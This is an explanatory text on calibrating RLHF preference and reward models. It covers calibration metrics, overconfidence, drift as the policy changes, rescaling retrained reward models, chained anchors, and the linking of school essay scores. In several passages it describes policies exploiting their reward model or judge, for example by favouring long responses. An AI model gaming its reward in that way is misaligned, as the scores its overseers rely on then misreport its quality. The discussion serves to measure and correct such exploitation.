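Even if a policy wins by exploiting its judge's taste for long responses, the preference model may still predict that judge's choices correctly. A preference model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the frequencies with which judges choose. Out of all the pairs where it gives the first response a 73% chance of winning, judges should prefer the first response in 73%. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability, calibration requires

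$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration doesn't make scores absolute. Changing a prompt's offset changes none of the predictions, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have arbitrary offsets.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, show how misleading it can be to read a raw score as a probability. They applied the sigmoid to the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and compared the results with whether each answer was correct. The sigmoid gave 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. The sigmoid converts a score into the probability of beating a response that scores zero, and comparisons don't determine how good such a response is. The reward model itself wasn't at fault, since after calibration with 100 labels its probabilities were more accurate than those of the researchers' own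 judge on two of four benchmarks.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, we sort held-out pairs into bins by predicted probability and compare each bin's average prediction with the judges' choices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, uses ten bins between 0 and 1. Giving one response a 30% chance means giving the other 70%, so we only need to look at the response the model favours. The table shows an invented example with 200 pairs per bin.

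| Predicted probability for the favoured response | Share of judges who chose it | Predicted log-odds | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.73 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 2.94 | 2.12 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the first two columns, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. Here it is about 0.05. With 200 pairs per bin, chance alone moves the observed shares by 2 to 4 percentage points, so a much smaller test could miss this miscalibration.

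A model can have a low ECE without being useful. If the two responses appear in random order, a model that always gives the first one a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which response is better. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore rely more on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a model can only get a better (lower) score by separating likely winners from likely losers.

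Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model predicts 75% on every pair, and the answer it rates higher wins 90% of the time on coding prompts and 60% on writing prompts. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the model looks calibrated overall, but its score gaps are too small for coding and too large for writing. Corrections fitted on one kind of prompt may not transfer to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a correction on mathematics answers for a language model's ordinary token probabilities, then applied it to four other subjects. The ECE rose in all four, including from 0.20 to 0.30 for instruction following. The same procedure lowered the ECE in all four for the judge they had trained to output decisions directly.

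### Overconfidence stretches the unit

In the table, the observed log-odds are 0.72 times the predicted ones in every row. The model gets the order right, but every gap between scores is 1.39 times too large. We can estimate the correction by fitting a single number $a$ to held-out choices,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(a\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big),$$

and multiplying all the scores by it. Agnihotri and Kapoor found a slope of 0.72 for the ordinary token probabilities in mathematics. They also fitted an added constant, because their judges assess one answer at a time. A reward model's predictions for pairs have no use for a constant, since swapping the two responses must turn $p$ into $1-p$.

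Overconfidence weakens the KL penalty in training. If scores of 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 1.39 and 4.17, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ and equal base probabilities gives C 93% of the time instead of 84%. Keeping the original scores and lowering $\beta$ to 0.72 would have the same effect.

One cause of overconfidence is reducing split votes to a single majority label, which Fang and colleagues describe as standard in their paper on variance-aware reward models. Suppose three judges vote on each pair, and each prefers B to A with probability 0.73. The majority then prefers B 82% of the time, and a model trained on majority labels learns a score gap between B and A of 1.53 instead of 1. The model is well calibrated for the majority of three judges but overconfident about any one of them. Training on the share of votes for each response avoids this.

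### When the policy changes

Held-out data can only be used to check calibration on the kinds of responses it contains. During training, the policy starts to write different kinds of responses, and the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

In theory, the policy could improve a lot without the scores losing calibration. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which depends only on the response's score $r$. Among responses to the same prompt with the same score, the proportion that the reward model overrates therefore stays the same as under the base policy. But training moves the policy towards scores that the base policy hardly ever reached. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error that adds 3 points to a response's score makes that response $e^{30}$ (about $10^{13}$) times as likely relative to the others. The policy can end up mostly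 producing responses so rare under the base policy that no calibration test included them.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues looked for this problem in early chatbots at Anthropic. They trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices and plotted accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores. Models trained only on helpfulness judgements were very well calibrated. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, with score gaps that were too small. They concluded that a gain in reward should produce a predictable win rate, as long as the policy's scores stayed within the range tested.

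To see what happened outside that range, they split the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies on one model's scores and used the other to check them. Each model had its own offset, so before comparing scores they subtracted each model's average on several thousand shared samples. The two models agreed early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The true error could be larger than this difference, since both models may overrate the same responses.

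Crowdworkers also compared saved versions of a policy directly, and their choices showed less improvement than the reward model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the predictions were for single responses at the end of existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the models from beginning to end. Miscalibration may account for some of the rest.

Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on pairs where both responses scored highly. This alone doesn't show miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should then predict close to even odds.

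As a remedy, they collected new comparisons of responses from the latest policies, roughly weekly for about five weeks, and trained new reward models on the old and new data together. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the original model's responses but only 67% of those between the newest policies' responses, which were harder to tell apart. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained with some of the newer comparisons to one trained only with the original ones.

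*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the reward model without collecting new labels. It retrains the reward model at intervals on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy has become more likely to generate. This improved on baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot training. However, reweighting can't help with kinds of responses that don't appear in the old data.

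Fu and colleagues use the predicted probability of beating the starting model as the reward. They compared this prediction with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two matched well until the policy began to exploit the reward model, and the relationship weakened above a predicted probability of about 0.8. That probability corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, so this evidence suggests that larger leads were unreliable.

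The judge in that test was a language model, which could be biased. In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues checked GPT-5-nano's verdicts against those of two people on 200 comparisons. The policy's win rate was 70.0% and 71.5% according to the two people and 68.5% according to GPT-5-nano. Each person agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the comparisons. A language model can therefore estimate an average win rate quite well while often disagreeing with people about individual responses.

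Mathematics allows a stricter test because answers are either right or wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on 1,024 answers by four other language models, left it unchanged, and used its probability that an answer was correct as the reward for training a small Qwen model. Over 25,600 answers written during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the token probabilities of the language model it was built from. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the Qwen model's true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the Qwen model was learning to exploit the judge.

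On a harder set of problems, the same judge was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones well. The researchers attribute this to the calibration data, which had a more ordinary mix of difficulty. A change of prompts can therefore upset calibration as much as a change of policy can. The training runs show that calibration can survive some training, but they aren't strong evidence about preference models under long optimisation. They lasted only 50 to 100 steps, and correctness may be harder to fake than the qualities people reward when they compare chatbots.

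### When the reward model changes

A retrained reward model can have a new offset and a new unit even if it ranks responses just as before. To translate between the two scales, we can have both models score a common set of responses and fit a line,

$$r_{\text{new}} = m\, r_{\text{old}} + c,$$

where $m$ is the change of unit and $c$ the shift. The residuals, which are the differences between the actual new scores and the line, show whether one line can describe the change. In this example, D and E are two further responses to the same prompt as A, B and C.

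| Response | Old score | New score | Line fitted to all five | Residual | Line fitted without E | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | −0.6 | 5.0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 8.0 | 9.2 | −1.2 | 11.0 | −3.0 |

Fitting all five responses gives $m = 0.9$ and $c = 5.6$. C and E then have equally large residuals, because E lies at the end of the line and pulls it down. Leaving out one response at a time shows that E is the outlier. The other four fit perfectly without E, with $m = 1.5$ and $c = 5$, but leaving out C instead still gives a poor fit.

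On the line without E, an old score of 2 corresponds to a new score of 8, so a filter that kept responses scoring at least 2 should now keep those scoring at least 8. The penalty weight $\beta$ should rise by half to have the same effect as before. The slope of 1.5 also suggests that something is wrong with the unit, because the slope would be close to 1 if both models were calibrated to the same judges. The old model predicts that B beats A 73% of the time, and the new one predicts 82%. New judgements of similar pairs could show which prediction is more accurate.

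We can't tell from the line which model is wrong about E. The old model predicts that E beats C 73% of the time, while the new one predicts 18%, so we should ask judges to compare E with C. Dropping E just because it doesn't fit the line would be risky. If developers retrained the model because the policy had learned to write responses like E, the line is least reliable for the responses that the policy now produces.

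When scores are noisy, the estimated conversion also depends on which model's scores we predict from the other's. If we use all five responses but predict the old scores from the new ones, one old point corresponds to 1.3 new points instead of 0.9. These estimates differ too much for either to be a trustworthy conversion.

Each prompt can also have its own offset $c$, which we have to estimate from responses to that prompt, even if the unit $m$ is similar across prompts. Subtracting each model's average score over a shared dataset, as Bai and colleagues did, corrects only the overall shift. This is enough to compare average scores on those prompts, but not to translate a score on a new prompt.

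### When the anchor changes

Replacing an anchor is simpler if Bradley-Terry holds, because one comparison between the old and new anchors gives the shift in scores. Suppose a developer trains a policy in ten stages and uses each stage's policy as the anchor for the next. If each stage's policy wins 62% of comparisons with the previous one, a gain of 0.5 in log-odds, the total gain is 5.

Every link in this chain has some error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{10} = 0.32$. Getting each link to 0.1 takes about 425 judgements, or 4,250 in all. We could also use fewer links, or spend all the judgements on comparing the final policy directly with the first anchor. The table compares these options. Its last column shows the gain we would measure if judges answered at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and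 colleagues assumed.

| Links | Judgements per link | Standard error of the total | Measured gain with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,250 | 0.19 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2,125 | 0.12 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 850 | 0.17 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 425 | 0.32 | 4.5 |

The direct comparison has a smaller standard error than the chain of ten, despite saturation. But it depends on about 28 losses out of 4,250 comparisons, so even a few random answers from careless judges distort it badly. The chain of ten is less sensitive to such answers. Two to five links are a reasonable compromise if the developer has kept the intermediate policies.

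Errors in the same direction accumulate along a chain faster than independent ones. Suppose the new policy's response always appears first, and the judge's preference for the first response adds 0.1 to its score. A chain of ten comparisons then has an error of 1.0, while a direct comparison has an error of 0.1. A bias towards long responses is harder to detect because, if every policy writes longer responses than the last, the bias inflates the direct comparison as much as the chain, and the two agree.

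Cycles are an even worse problem. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, a policy that moves from C to B to A and back to C gains 0.41 at each step. After nine steps, the chained score has risen by 3.6, although the policy is back where it started.

Comparing policies that are two or more stages apart can reveal such problems. Two gains of 0.5 should add up to 1, so the later policy should beat the earlier one 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues expected real gaps to be smaller than such sums, even if each gap was well calibrated. The survey of Bradley-Terry models by Fang and colleagues describes a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for a much wider class of models based on score differences. Under this condition, the later policy only has to win at least 62% of the time, the rate for each stage alone. An accurately measured rate of 67% would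 therefore rule out additive log-odds but not a common scale with a different link function.

### Evidence from school essays

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils' writing from different years. No More Marking runs a scheme in which judges choose the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns the choices into scores. The scheme has assessed over 2 million pieces since 2016, according to No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales*. Its *How to add public anchors to an in-house task* explains that a school can add anchor scripts with known scores to its own judging task, where judges compare them with its pupils' work.

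In 2019–20 the scheme instead kept the distribution of scores the same from year to year, according to No More Marking's *Measuring primary writing*. This made grades easy to compare, but it assumed that the average pupil's performance hadn't changed. Like centring a policy's scores on its own average, this method hides any overall improvement. The scheme planned to return to linking for 2020–21, because lockdowns had made the assumption unreasonable.

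In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), Ofqual, England's exams regulator, tested how accurately judges can link two scales. It used pupils' work from the National Reference Test, whose booklets share enough questions for statisticians to estimate each booklet's difficulty. The researchers chose pairs of booklets with no questions in common and asked experienced examiners which of two pupils' scripts was better, allowing for differences in difficulty. From these choices they estimated how many marks on one booklet were worth a given mark on the other. In a logistic regression of the choices on the difference in marks, with intercept $\beta_0$ and slope $\beta_1$, the two scripts are evenly matched when that difference is $-\beta_0/\beta_1$.

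The researchers ran 17 such exercises and compared the results with the statistical estimates at three grade boundaries. In English, the average difference was less than 1 mark out of 25, whichever method they used. This was an easy test because the English booklets were equally difficult, so a method that always reported no difference would have passed too. The mathematics booklets differed by up to 2 marks out of 50 at the grade boundaries, and some of the judges' results were further from the statistical estimates. The researchers found the judges' results and the statistical estimates largely in close agreement.

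In English, a single shift gave more precise results than a conversion that could vary along the scale. If a reward model's unit changes as well as its offset, its scores need the more flexible conversion, which takes a larger number of common responses to reach the same precision.

The examiners linked the booklets by comparing pupils' scripts directly, not through anchor scripts, and all the scripts came from a single year. The study therefore supports the accuracy of one link but doesn't measure how errors build up over many. Some earlier research found that examiners were too severe on pupils who took harder papers. If tests became steadily harder, this bias would add up from year to year. Links between policies also face another problem, because policies, unlike these pupils, have had thousands of attempts to learn what makes a particular preference model choose one response over another.
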